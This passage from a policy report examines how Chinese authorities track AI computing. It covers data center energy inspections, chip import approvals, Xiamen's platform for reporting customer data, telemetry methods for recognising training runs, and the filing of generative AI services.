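Some investors probably cancelled projects because they couldn't find customers or chips, not because they were refused approval. The cancellations also did little to slow national growth, since reported AI capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, just after the review. The November 2026 commentary still criticized some regions for planning far ahead of demand while hardware stood idle. The review seems to have stopped weak projects without ending the competition between local governments that led to them.

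### Energy inspections

Data centers need approval before they open and face energy inspections once they are running. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization listed 94 computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks for its 2026 inspections, and another 17 for a more detailed check of their energy efficiency. Many entries are single buildings. The three state telecom carriers run 28 of the 94, which also include two buildings of the AI company SenseTime's computing center and sites belonging to Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance and DeepSeek don't appear by name, but they could be tenants in some of the other buildings.

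All 111 had to inspect themselves and deliver stamped reports by 11 September. The commission then uses those reports to choose which sites to visit.

Companies disclose more in the detailed check than the word "energy" suggests. MIIT's manual for inspectors, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), covers large data centers and other major energy users, with a suggested minimum of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would run about 900 H100s around the clock, before cooling. Each company has to provide:

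- its unified social credit code and the data center's address;
- whether it uses the center itself, rents out racks or sells computing services;
- the number of servers and the proportions with ordinary processors and with GPUs;
- what the center's computing is for;
- electricity use for each month, both in total and for the computing equipment alone.

MIIT lists "AI training" and "AI inference" as separate examples of what a center's computing might be for, a distinction that the joint survey of spring 2025 didn't make. Provincial authorities must also send MIIT a table with one line per inspected center, including its business model, purpose and types of server. The ministry could therefore compile a list of large data centers whose owners say they train AI models there.

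If a company like Tencent reports using a building for its own AI training, the entry gives the developer's name, the location and the purpose. If a landlord reports renting out racks, the entry names only the landlord, because the form has no field for customers. Companies can also list the purpose as "mixed", which is probably an honest answer for most cloud companies.

The information arrives late as well. The 94 larger facilities had to report on 2025 in September 2026, so an inspector could learn about a training run 20 months after it started. MIIT's monthly figures also cover whole centers, not individual tenants.

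Inspectors have no say in who uses a data center. Under the manual, they examine meters and original records, and send the company written recommendations if it wastes energy. Shanghai also threatens legal action over violations. Neither the manual nor Shanghai's notice gives inspectors a reason to stop a training run that uses electricity efficiently.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centers

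The chip rules more directly affect who can train a large model. In November 2025 the government told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

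The instruction could affect a large part of the industry. Reuters found that AI data center projects had attracted over 100 billion dollars in state funding since 2021, and that most data centers in China had received some state help with construction. But the sources didn't know whether the instruction applied to the whole country, and they didn't identify the agency behind it.

They did describe one project that the instruction had stopped. A private technology company had planned to use Nvidia chips in a northwestern province and had received state funding, but it suspended the project before construction began.

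To apply such a rule, officials need to know a project's funding, its stage of construction and the origin of its chips. The joint survey already covered the chips' origin. The instruction, as Reuters described it, does not cover projects that a company builds entirely with its own money, so some data centers built by the largest developers may be exempt.

The NDRC also promotes Chinese chips by example. 赵广立 (2026) reported in *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* that the NDRC used its July 2026 press conference to present the supercomputing internet's Zhengzhou site, which runs on Chinese chips, as a model project.

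### Permission to buy Nvidia's chips

The largest technology companies face a different control, over chips they want to import with their own money. The main case is Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 (1 P at FP16) but has more memory. American export controls had made such chips scarce in China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing then held back the imports.

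In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips. To get approval, each company had to state how many chips it needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report on a story in The Information. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, adds that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs. The South China Morning Post had its own source for the plan to let selected companies buy the chips, but the conditions come from The Information.

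The first chips arrived that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

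By early November several major internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, but Beijing still hadn't approved imports on a large scale. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report citing people familiar with the matter.

Ten thousand H200s match the cluster in the earlier example almost exactly, so each of these companies received enough for the 10^25 FLOP run. The Information expected total approvals to stay below 200,000 chips, or at most 200 EFLOPS, equal to 9% of China's AI capacity in June 2026. The chips in Hong Kong, which officials are keeping out by withholding approval, amount to 600 EFLOPS, equal to 27% of that capacity.

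The Information also reported that officials wanted the H200s to go into training, while companies gave priority to Chinese chips for inference. If so, an application gives officials unusually direct answers to several of the five questions, because a named developer says which chip it wants, how many, and that they are for training models. Officials get this information before the chips arrive, and it covers clusters that may never appear on a dispatch platform. They would still need the data center's location and some record of how the company used the chips. None of the reports mentions checks on either.

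MIIT has taken a similar interest in the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful product that Nvidia designed for professional workstations. In September 2026 the ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to report how many they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). That report draws on Liu's story in The Information, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, which says the government had signaled that it might allow the purchases.

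By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of these cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report. One source said Nvidia might deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers had asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Nvidia's production may limit these purchases more than any decision in Beijing.

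### Published rules and private instructions

Chinese authorities often regulate through "window guidance" (窗口指导), verbal or written instructions to companies or local governments. China Economic Review's *Beijing freezes plant approvals for energy-storage batteries* (2026) describes a recent example from the battery industry, where regulators including MIIT had allowed no new factories since May 2026. An adviser to some of the manufacturers considered the freeze a form of window guidance that could end when demand required it. Such an instruction can stop a whole industry from building without a rule that outsiders can find.

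The controls on data centers are partly public, but what is known about the chip restrictions comes almost entirely from unnamed people.

| Control | How it is known | Who applies or reports | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy review and green power | Published rules; press accounts of the 2026 changes | Owner of a planned data center | No named company |
| Energy inspection | Published notices and forms | Operator of a listed facility | None, since it isn't a permit |
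| Chinese chips in state-funded centers | Reuters, from two unnamed sources | Project with state funding | One private project in the northwest |
| H200 purchases | The Information, the Financial Times and Reuters, from unnamed sources | Selected large technology companies | Large-scale imports, but no named company |
| RTX Pro 5500 purchases | The Information, from two unnamed sources | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | None reported |

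MIIT and the NDRC did not respond when Reuters asked about the H200s. Private instructions let officials change the numbers quickly and treat companies differently without explaining why, and they also make refusals hard to find. In July, officials told DeepSeek and other companies to expect approval. The Financial Times did not name DeepSeek among the first recipients, but that doesn't show that anyone turned it down.

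### How much the state decides

The H200 approvals resemble allocation by government order much more than the dispatch platforms do. Officials decide which companies may import the chips and how many each receives, and they prefer certain uses. They can also enforce the limit well enough that 600,000 chips remain in Hong Kong even though some of China's richest companies want them.

Judging by prices, the limit seems hard to evade in bulk. By late October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. If unofficial sellers could easily supply thousands of servers, competition should have kept the price from tripling, though strong demand for AI explains part of the rise. At the October price, 10,000 chips would cost 7.5 billion yuan, 5 billion more than a year earlier. Tencent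 could afford this, since it invested more than ten times as much in 2025.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Sellers were also offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow it to sell to China, for more than 20 million yuan each. A university purchase result from 21 October lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Two cards are too few to train a frontier model, but the university's decision to publish the purchase suggests it didn't expect trouble over it.

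Local governments' policies don't always support Beijing's aims. Shanghai's voucher forms still allowed for Nvidia chips after the central government reportedly banned them from new state-funded data centers. This weakens the incentive to switch away from Nvidia, though it doesn't break the reported rule, which concerns construction. If the November commentary is right, local governments also kept planning oversized data centers after the NDRC's review.

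Officials therefore have the most power over a few large companies that want many foreign chips at once, including several of China's leading model developers. Officials have less power over small purchases and accelerators already in the country. The site and energy rules apply to more companies, but they mostly determine where a data center goes and what it costs to run.

Much of this influence depends on Chinese companies still wanting Nvidia's chips. The reported purchase approvals don't cover Chinese accelerators, so a developer that switches to Huawei's may not have to tell anyone how many it needs or why. If Beijing succeeds in replacing foreign chips, it will also lose the applications in which large developers now describe their training plans.

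## Whether customers are reported by name

A company that rents out accelerators has to know who its customers are, because China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires providers of cloud services, server hosting and rented server space to get each customer's real identity when signing a contract. The Cybersecurity Law also requires these providers to help the police and state security agencies with investigations. Officials who already suspect a particular company can therefore ask its provider about it. To find a developer they haven't heard of, they would need providers to send them customers' names routinely.

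Xiamen, in Fujian province, has designed a system with a field for a tenant's name, which the data center surveys and the energy inspectors' forms lack. A technical manual for the city's dispatch platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), describes how a computing center's software should report to the platform, with one interface for daily figures and another for contracts.

### What a computing center reports

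| Subject | What the center sends |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | An ID for each one, with its make, model, speed and server |
| Customers | Name, unified social credit code and industry |
| Rented capacity | P rented by each customer that day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips |
| Customers' use | 24 hourly readings for each customer, covering GPUs, GPU memory, ordinary processors, main memory, storage and network |
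| Sales | Capacity sold and unsold, number of customers, new customers that month |
| Contracts | Number, customer's name and code, signing date, amount, start and end dates, field of application, description and attached files |

Every center reports the same credit code for a customer, so the platform can add up the computing power a developer rents across Xiamen, except what it rents through subsidiaries.

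The hardware data is also more detailed than in the joint survey of spring 2025, which asked for the number of chips at a site. But no field connects an accelerator to the customer using it. An official would know that a company rents 40 P of Nvidia capacity, which could mean 40 H100s or about 130 of the slower A800s. If the center has only one model of Nvidia chip, the official can work out which model the company is using. The manual has no field for the links between servers, and it doesn't set a numerical precision for stating a chip's speed. If the speed is a range, centers report the top of it.

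Two of the fields have misleading names. "Compute usage" (算力使用量) is the capacity a customer has rented, whether or not the machines are running. The "GPU usage rate" (GPU使用率) for a whole center is the share of its capacity that it has rented out. If customers have rented 50 P of a 100 P pool, the rate is 50%, even if no customer is running anything.

The hourly readings, by contrast, must be meant to show how busy the machines are. The manual calls them utilization (利用率) without defining the word, but in its sample data one customer's GPU figure rises from 48% at 5 a.m. to 95% at 10 a.m. and falls to 45% by midnight. The share a customer rents wouldn't change like that within a day. The center sends one figure per customer per hour, so a company with 100 busy accelerators and 100 idle ones would presumably appear at about 50%. Together with the rented capacity, a month of readings would give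 officials a rough idea of how much computing each customer had used.

Officials could also check the figures against each other. The capacity rented by named customers should add up to the total the center has sold. If a center has sold 1,000 P and its named customers account for only 600 P, at least one customer is missing from the list. The combined speed of the accelerators should also equal the capacity sold plus the capacity left over. A center could pass both checks by leaving out a customer and that customer's machines. But it would have to do so every day, and its chip count would no longer match the one in the joint survey unless it had left those machines out of the survey too.

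### Thirteen purposes, none of them training

For each contract, the center picks a field of application from a list of 13: transport, manufacturing, healthcare, government services, finance, education, culture and tourism, cities, commerce, supply chains, agriculture, the ocean, and industrial parks. Model training isn't on the list, so if a company rented 500 accelerators to train a general-purpose language model, the center would have to choose a category that doesn't fit or leave the entry blank. An official who searched the database by code would not find the training run.

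The customer's industry code doesn't help much either. The manual uses the 20 broad sections of China's national classification. An AI developer would normally come under information transmission, software and information technology, a section that also includes the telecom carriers and every ordinary software company.

The list probably reflects what the city wants to show. China Daily's *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026) reports that the city's main AI computing center has 45 "application scenarios" in 12 sectors, including healthcare, education and manufacturing. A code for each sector makes such figures easy to produce. Officials who want to show that local industry uses AI have little need for a code that separates training from inference.

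The purpose could still appear in the free-text description or in the attached files, which presumably include the contract itself, but someone would have to read them to find it. Officials would also need the files or the daily figures to learn how much computing power a deal covers, because the contract interface has a field for the price but not for the amount.

### From the manual to actual reports

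The manual is evidence of what Xiamen's officials want to receive, but nobody has published the data that centers actually send. The manual is version 1.0 and reads like a working document. One example uses codes that are missing from its list of indicators. The manual marks technical fields such as the digital signature as "required", but its tables of indicators have no column for this, so a programmer can't tell whether the platform would reject a report without customers' names.

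The sample program contains made-up records for two "Baidu resource pools" and their customers. The name may refer to a Baidu center that was expected to participate early, or it may just be a familiar placeholder. Each report in the program carries the previous day's date. If real reports work the same way, the city would learn a new customer's name within a day or so of the lease starting, whereas getting the same name from a voucher claim can take months.

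Each report must also give the resource pool's type, and the only permitted value is "public". If Xiamen uses the word as MIIT's interconnection plan seems to, the interface covers a cloud company's rental business but not a cluster it keeps for its own models.

Xiamen is also a small place in computing terms. Its public capacity was 2,660 P in April 2026, according to China Daily, or about 0.12% of the national total at the end of June. If a developer rented all of it, the 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example would take

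10^25 ÷ (2,660 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 9.4 million seconds,

or 109 days. A developer of frontier models is unlikely to choose Xiamen for its main run. The manual matters more as proof that a Chinese city could design such a system, with ordinary software and a company code that already exists, and that larger cities could copy it.

### Who has to connect

The manual describes its users simply as "computing centers" (各算力中心). It doesn't list the centers that must connect, cite a law or set a penalty, and the city's published policies don't settle the question:

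- *厦门市促进人工智能产业发展若干措施* (2023), the city's first set of AI measures, called for a municipal dispatch platform and for Xiamen to take part in a province-wide one.
- *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) promoted unified dispatch of the public AI capacity that different owners had built. It stated this as an aim, without ordering any owner to join, and it expired on 31 December 2025, weeks after the date on the manual.
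- The AI measures that took effect in April 2026 contain one short paragraph on computing power, which encourages companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals to use more of it.

The city doesn't seem to have made connection to the platform a condition of its support for new data centers. 厦门市数据管理局's *关于厦门市2023年度人工智能补助申报指南的通知* offers help with financing to owners who build or add more than 100 P at FP16. They must be local companies with no recent serious accidents or legal violations, and they must submit a construction plan, an investment plan and proof that they have registered the project. The guide doesn't require them to connect the finished center to the platform.

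Subsidies for customers are a more likely source of pressure. The 2024 notice set aside up to 50 million yuan a year to refund as much as half of what companies paid for "qualifying" AI computing services. If every refund were at the full rate, the budget would support 100 million yuan of rentals. At the 10 yuan an hour assumed earlier, that would rent about 1,140 accelerators for a full year. At 1 P each, they would amount to more than two-fifths of the city's public capacity in April 2026. If only connected centers qualified, most providers would be under strong pressure to connect. The notice doesn't define "qualifying", so the city may or may not have imposed that condition.

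A newer scheme ties the money more explicitly to public capacity. Companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan a year on "public AI computing" can get 10% back, on top of city and district subsidies of up to 60%. The rebate is capped at 250,000 yuan, which a customer reaches by spending 2.5 million yuan, the cost of about 29 accelerators for a year. This gives small customers a reason to use a connected center but makes little difference to a developer that wants thousands of machines.

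Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold customer details. In June 2026 Xiamen opened a "token supermarket", where companies, universities and individual developers pay by the token for models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. 黄 (2026) reported in the *Strait Herald* (海峡导报) that Xiamen Information Group runs the service, with guidance from the city's data administration, and that it relies on Xiamen's public computing platform. The platform in the manual has a slightly different name. If the two are the same, a computing center that follows the manual in full would send its customer list and contracts to a system on which another company sells AI services. The encryption that the manual requires protects the data only on the way to the platform.

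### What other places ask for

Few other authorities have published anything as detailed as Xiamen's manual. The closest are Shanghai's June 2026 call for computing partners, Jiangxi's voucher rules and MIIT's January 2026 notice on automated monitoring. Two industry associations have also drafted standards. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), from an e-commerce association in Guangxi, is for platforms that monitor computing power. *算力服务平台能力评估* (2026), from Shenzhen's Internet of Things association, is for rating platforms that rent out computing power.

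| Document | Customers' names | Other information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiamen manual | Every customer, daily | Capacity rented, hourly use, contracts | City's technical manual |
| Shanghai call for partners | Not mentioned in suppliers' duties | Type and scale of capacity | Applies to companies that join |
| Jiangxi voucher rules | Customers that claim a voucher | The rental behind the claim | In force |
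| MIIT monitoring notice | Not mentioned in press summaries | "Resource data" | In force |
| Guangxi draft | Absent from the collection list | Task type and duration, GPU load every minute | Working draft |
| Shenzhen draft | Not required | Total capacity, with logs kept by the platform | Draft for comment |

In Shanghai, the list of data that suppliers must report to the platform is open-ended, so it may include more than type and scale. Companies that join as users rent computing power through the platform, so the city gets their names directly. But each company can apply in only one category, so a cloud company that joins as a supplier can't also join as a user, even if it trains its own models.

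Subsidy programs also collect customers' names. Jiangxi handles its vouchers through the provincial dispatch platform, so the customer's name goes directly to a provincial system. In Shanghai, providers likewise use the city's dispatch platform to file claims for their customers with the Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会). Customers that pay the full price don't appear in the claims.

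Beijing's development area (北京经开区) has to combine bills from different providers because its yearly cap applies to each customer's total. Applicants submit each contract with a usage statement stamped by the provider. Officials combine the bills by hand for a limited group of companies, whereas Xiamen's platform could do this automatically for all customers of connected centers.

The Guangxi draft deserves little weight. It names no drafters, and the English title on its cover belongs to a standard for clinical examinations. But it shows that a monitoring system can collect detailed information about use without identifying users. Platforms would record the type, priority and duration of each task and sample GPU load at least once a minute. They would encrypt information about users and mask personal details such as names and identity numbers. An official with this data might see that someone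 had been running one very large task for a month, which is more than Xiamen's codes would reveal about the purpose. To find out who it was, the official would have to ask the data center.

Under the Shenzhen draft, the platform keeps the detailed records. Its operator must log data processing, model training and inference from start to finish and keep the logs for at least six months. A platform that wants a rating shows the logs to the assessor, who also looks at the capacity the platform owns or can send jobs to but doesn't need a list of customers. If operators followed this standard, officials investigating a training run a few months later could find a record of it, provided they knew which platform to ask.

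### Whether the names leave the city

Xiamen's manual lists only one destination for the data, the municipal platform. It neither requires nor prohibits passing customers' names on to Fujian province or Beijing.

Fujian's government receives the names of some computing customers through its own subsidy program. In 2026 福建省工业和信息化厅, the province's industry department, told cities to upload the name and credit code of every company they planned to recommend for AI funding, including those seeking a refund for computing services. Xiamen had no limit on the number of applicants for this refund.

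In its 2025 notice, the department offered the refund to AI companies that bought computing power to develop and train models, expressly including general-purpose large models. Provincial officials can therefore use the application forms, rather than data from data centers, to list companies that say they train models on rented machines. The list covers only companies that apply, but it still identifies model developers more directly than Xiamen's 13 codes can.

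Data from computing centers could reach the central government by at least two routes. The first is through the Siming center, which the Siming district government developed with China Mobile's local branch and which joined the national computing network in April 2026. The center accounts for more than 2,200 of Xiamen's 2,660 P, including machines that belong to others, so most of the city's public capacity already has some kind of national connection. China Daily's report describes the center's services and subsidies but not the data it sends to the network.

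The second route is Fujian's regional interconnection node. The "business information" that it is to send to the national node could include customers.

MIIT's January notice, by contrast, concerns "computing resource data" (算力资源数据), a term that suggests machines rather than customers. The Guangxi draft, which cites this notice, has platforms report automatically to higher-level monitoring nodes, but the data it requires them to collect does not include names. These are signs that routine monitoring data goes to Beijing without customer names, though neither document rules out names being sent separately.

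The size of the ministry's database doesn't show whether it includes readings for individual customers. If 10,000 customers across China each produced the 144 readings a day that Xiamen's manual requires (six an hour), they would add 1.4 million readings a day, or about half a billion a year. MIIT's platform has accumulated billions of records, so it could hold readings for all of these customers or for none.

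On this evidence, customers' names most likely stay with the provider or the city unless somebody applies for a subsidy. Provincial and central authorities could change that with little technical effort, since the credit code is the same everywhere and Xiamen's centers would already be sending it in a standard format. They would mainly have to persuade or order providers, who treat customer lists as commercial secrets, to report the names.

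## How a training run could be recognised

Suppose a larger city copied Xiamen's system, so that an official could look up a customer's rented capacity and hourly GPU readings for the past few months. To estimate the size of a training run from them, the official would use

training compute = capacity × efficiency × time.

Efficiency is again the share of their top speed that the accelerators achieve. At 40%, a customer with 5,000 P reaches 10^25 FLOP in

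10^25 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 50,000 P, about two-fifths of all the capacity in Shanghai in January 2026. A customer of that size would stand out without any calculation.

The official would get the capacity and the time from the daily reports. Nothing in Xiamen's manual gives the efficiency.

### Why the estimate is rough

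The hourly GPU reading can overstate efficiency. Monitoring software usually takes it from a counter on the chip, which on Nvidia's accelerators measures the share of time in which at least one program was running. A program that spends most of an hour waiting for data from memory still counts as running, so a chip can show 100% while performing a few percent of the calculations it could. If the readings averaged 95% over the 58 days and the official used that as the efficiency, the estimate would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the true figure.

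The readings show when the machines were idle, so the official can leave out a week lost to a hardware failure. The machines' efficiency the rest of the time depends on the chips, the links between them and the developer's skill. If that efficiency was between 25% and 50%, the run used between 6 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The capacity figure is uncertain too. Nvidia also quotes a speed of about 2 P for the H100 at FP16, but this applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Ordinary training doesn't allow this, but Xiamen's centers report the top of a chip's range, so 5,000 P in the records might be only 2,500 H100s. A run could also use more computation than the recorded capacity implies, because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision (FP8) as at FP16, and some developers do much of their training at FP8. Given all three uncertainties, 58 days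 on "5,000 P" could mean anything from 3 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

An estimate with an eightfold range can be used to tell a frontier developer from a start-up whose runs are a hundred times smaller, but not to determine whether a run crossed a legal limit of 10^25 operations. The total also includes failed runs and small experiments, so the final model probably took less computing than the estimate.

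A second method estimates a training run's computation from details the developer publishes about the model, and needs no hardware data. At six calculations per parameter per token, a model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. *China's AI Policies* (Jernite, Chen and colleagues) counts 15 organisations in China that have published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An official can learn from these releases that the 15 train large models, so data center records would matter mainly for runs still in progress and for developers that publish nothing.

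### Why a steady load isn't proof

The shape of the hourly readings gives a first clue to what a customer is doing. The daily rise and fall in the manual's sample data would fit a service that people use during the day. A training run does not need to slow down at night. If a customer's roughly 1,400 hourly readings over 58 days stay nearly level, apart from a few interruptions, training is a good guess.

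Accelerators that are only running models, not training them, can produce the same flat line. A company may run a finished model for weeks to write synthetic data, text on which it will later train another model. It may also be processing a huge archive of documents, or selling cheap capacity at night when fewer people use its chatbot.

Conversely, reinforcement learning is training that can be mistaken for inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, which a program or another model scores, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference and can take up most of the machine time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

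### What faster measurements can show

Measurements taken every second separate training from other work much better than hourly ones. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard counters on Nvidia chips once a second, including GPU use, memory use, power draw, temperature and data traffic. Their 1,404 runs on nine GPU models covered training, inference and other jobs such as scientific simulation and video rendering. A program that learned from labelled examples could tell training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time.

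Training leaves such a clear mark partly because of the correction step, in which the chip works out how to change the model's parameters. This step takes about twice as many calculations as processing the text, so training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as processing it alone.

Even with 98.2% accuracy, the program would raise many false alarms if few customers were training models. It correctly flagged 98.9% of training work but also wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Suppose the same rates apply to whole customers, and 20 of a city's 1,000 customers are training models. The program would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 that are doing something else. Watching for longer would remove the chance errors, but the program would still flag customers whose ordinary work always resembles training.

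Electrical measurements can be even more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested it on models that weren't used to develop it. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise, because the chip then mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws less power.

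*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learned only what permitted work looked like on one H200, without any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. An inspector could use this method to check a company's declaration that a machine only runs inference, but Xiamen's manual doesn't require such a declaration.

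Metering a whole building's power would be more practical than attaching probes to tens of thousands of accelerators. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter could detect. In a large run, all the accelerators calculate together and then pause together to exchange corrections, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In simulations, the paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

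The meter has to take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the method detected only a third of runs. An hourly average would cover about 3,600 cycles and erase the rhythm. The monthly electricity figures that MIIT's inspectors collect are even coarser.

The simulation also gave the main workload 90% of the peak power of all the AI work in the building. That fits a data center with one dominant user much better than one with a hundred tenants. Even a clear signal wouldn't identify the tenant. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they note that large batches of inference may produce a similar rhythm.

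None of the four studies tested Huawei's Ascend or any other Chinese accelerator. Rahman and Tajdari's program worked well on an Nvidia chip model that wasn't in its training data, provided the other eight were, but that doesn't show it would recognise training on another company's chips. Accuracy also falls when a user deliberately disguises the work.

The counters are the cheapest option for a Chinese city. Xiamen's centers already report several similar quantities, but hourly rather than every second as in the study, and without power draw for each customer. Even the Guangxi draft standard has GPU load only every minute. A center could analyse the readings on its own servers and send the city only a label for each customer, "training" or "other", though Xiamen's manual has no field for one. The center would also need control of the monitoring software, which it might not have when a customer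 rents whole servers and runs its own operating system.

### What developers file, and when

Officials can also start from the model and work back to the developer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs two filing procedures for AI, and many companies have to complete both.

The older procedure, algorithm filing (算法备案), dates from 2022. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people has ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of application and a self-assessment. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, describes this procedure as largely a formality.

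The filing of generative AI services (大模型备案) is much more demanding and comes before public release. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* (2025), sets out the steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets the filing form.
2. It tests its own model and prepares a safety assessment, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
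3. It gives officials accounts for trying the model both with and without its content filters.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model, then passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
5. The CAC reviews the case again and issues a filing number.

A company that doesn't pass changes its model or its documents and tries again. The regulator can therefore keep a model off the public market for a long time without formally refusing it.

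All of this comes too late to reveal a training run in progress. The average filing in Beijing in early 2026 took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If a developer applied on the day its 58-day run ended, the model would get its filing number about four months after training began. In practice it would take longer, because developers refine and test a model before offering it to anyone.

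The timing fits the filing system's original purpose, since a model can't spread unwelcome content until people can use it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the system to the CAC's worries about recommendation algorithms and faked images, which threatened the Communist Party's control of information.

### Who is on the list

The CAC publishes the names of services that have completed the filing. The list had 748 services at the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's next update reports 72 more in March and April. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a guide from Sabio, a consultancy that helps foreign companies with filings, puts the total at 988 by 30 June. That means 120 services joined in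 May and June, so the list has almost certainly passed 1,000 since then.

By the same date, another 598 applications had completed registration (登记), a lighter procedure for products that use somebody else's filed model without changing it.

The 988 services can't be counted as 988 training runs, because a company has to complete the full filing even if it only puts another developer's open model on its own servers or adjusts one with a few days of extra training. Hosting or adjusting a model in this way takes far less than 10^25 FLOP.

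The number of filings isn't a guide to scale either. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* (2025) found 66 registrations for Alibaba and three for DeepSeek. Trivium counted 250 to 300 approvals a month. The generative AI list has never grown nearly that fast, so Trivium's data presumably came from the older algorithm filing.

The regulator seems to enforce the requirement. Sabio reports that missing filings and registrations were one target of a national campaign in 2026. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products of all kinds by July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A company offering a large model to the Chinese public would therefore struggle to stay off the list for long.

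### Whether developers declare their hardware

The published rules and guides don't make clear what developers must disclose about the computing power used to train a model. According to Sabio, the full filing describes the model's "computing resources" along with its architecture and training methods. But the requirements vary by province, and he doesn't specify whether a developer has to state the number of chips, their type or how long they ran. Guangzhou's list of materials covers training data in some detail but doesn't mention computing power, and neither do the attachments that Bit Wise lists.

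The main technical standard for the filing, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, took effect in November 2025. It has chapters of requirements on training data, the model and safety measures, but none on computing power. The final version added detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data, according to the introduction to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, an English translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

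Two sets of rules from 2025 and 2026 deal with the labelling of AI-generated content and with services that imitate human companions. A duty to report training runs would fit more naturally in a general AI law. According to Merits & Tree's digest, the NDRC, which shares control of the monitoring and dispatch platform, was speeding up work on such a law in July 2026.

At least one model developer already collects this information internally. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for AI projects on campus, has fields for the number and maker of the accelerators used for training. If a project uses an outside cloud, its staff must also give the provider's name, ownership type and location, down to the province. The form covers projects still in development, so the university can learn about a run long before the CAC would.

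The form still doesn't provide enough to estimate training compute. It has the number of accelerators but not how long they ran, and the amount of training data but not the number of parameters, so each of the two estimation methods is missing one essential figure. The university may have modelled its questions on the regulator's, which would fit Sabio's mention of "computing resources", but the form doesn't confirm this.

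### Matching the two sets of names

The filing and the customer records in Xiamen's manual complement each other surprisingly well.

| Question | Generative AI filing | Customer record in Xiamen's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Hosting provider, according to Sabio | The data center that sends the report |
| What | "Computing resources", in unknown detail | The center's accelerators, with no link to the customer |
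| Who | Company offering the service | Customer's name and credit code |
| How much | Scale of the training data | Rented capacity and hourly readings |
| For what | The model's functions and training methods | One of 13 sectors, none of them model training |

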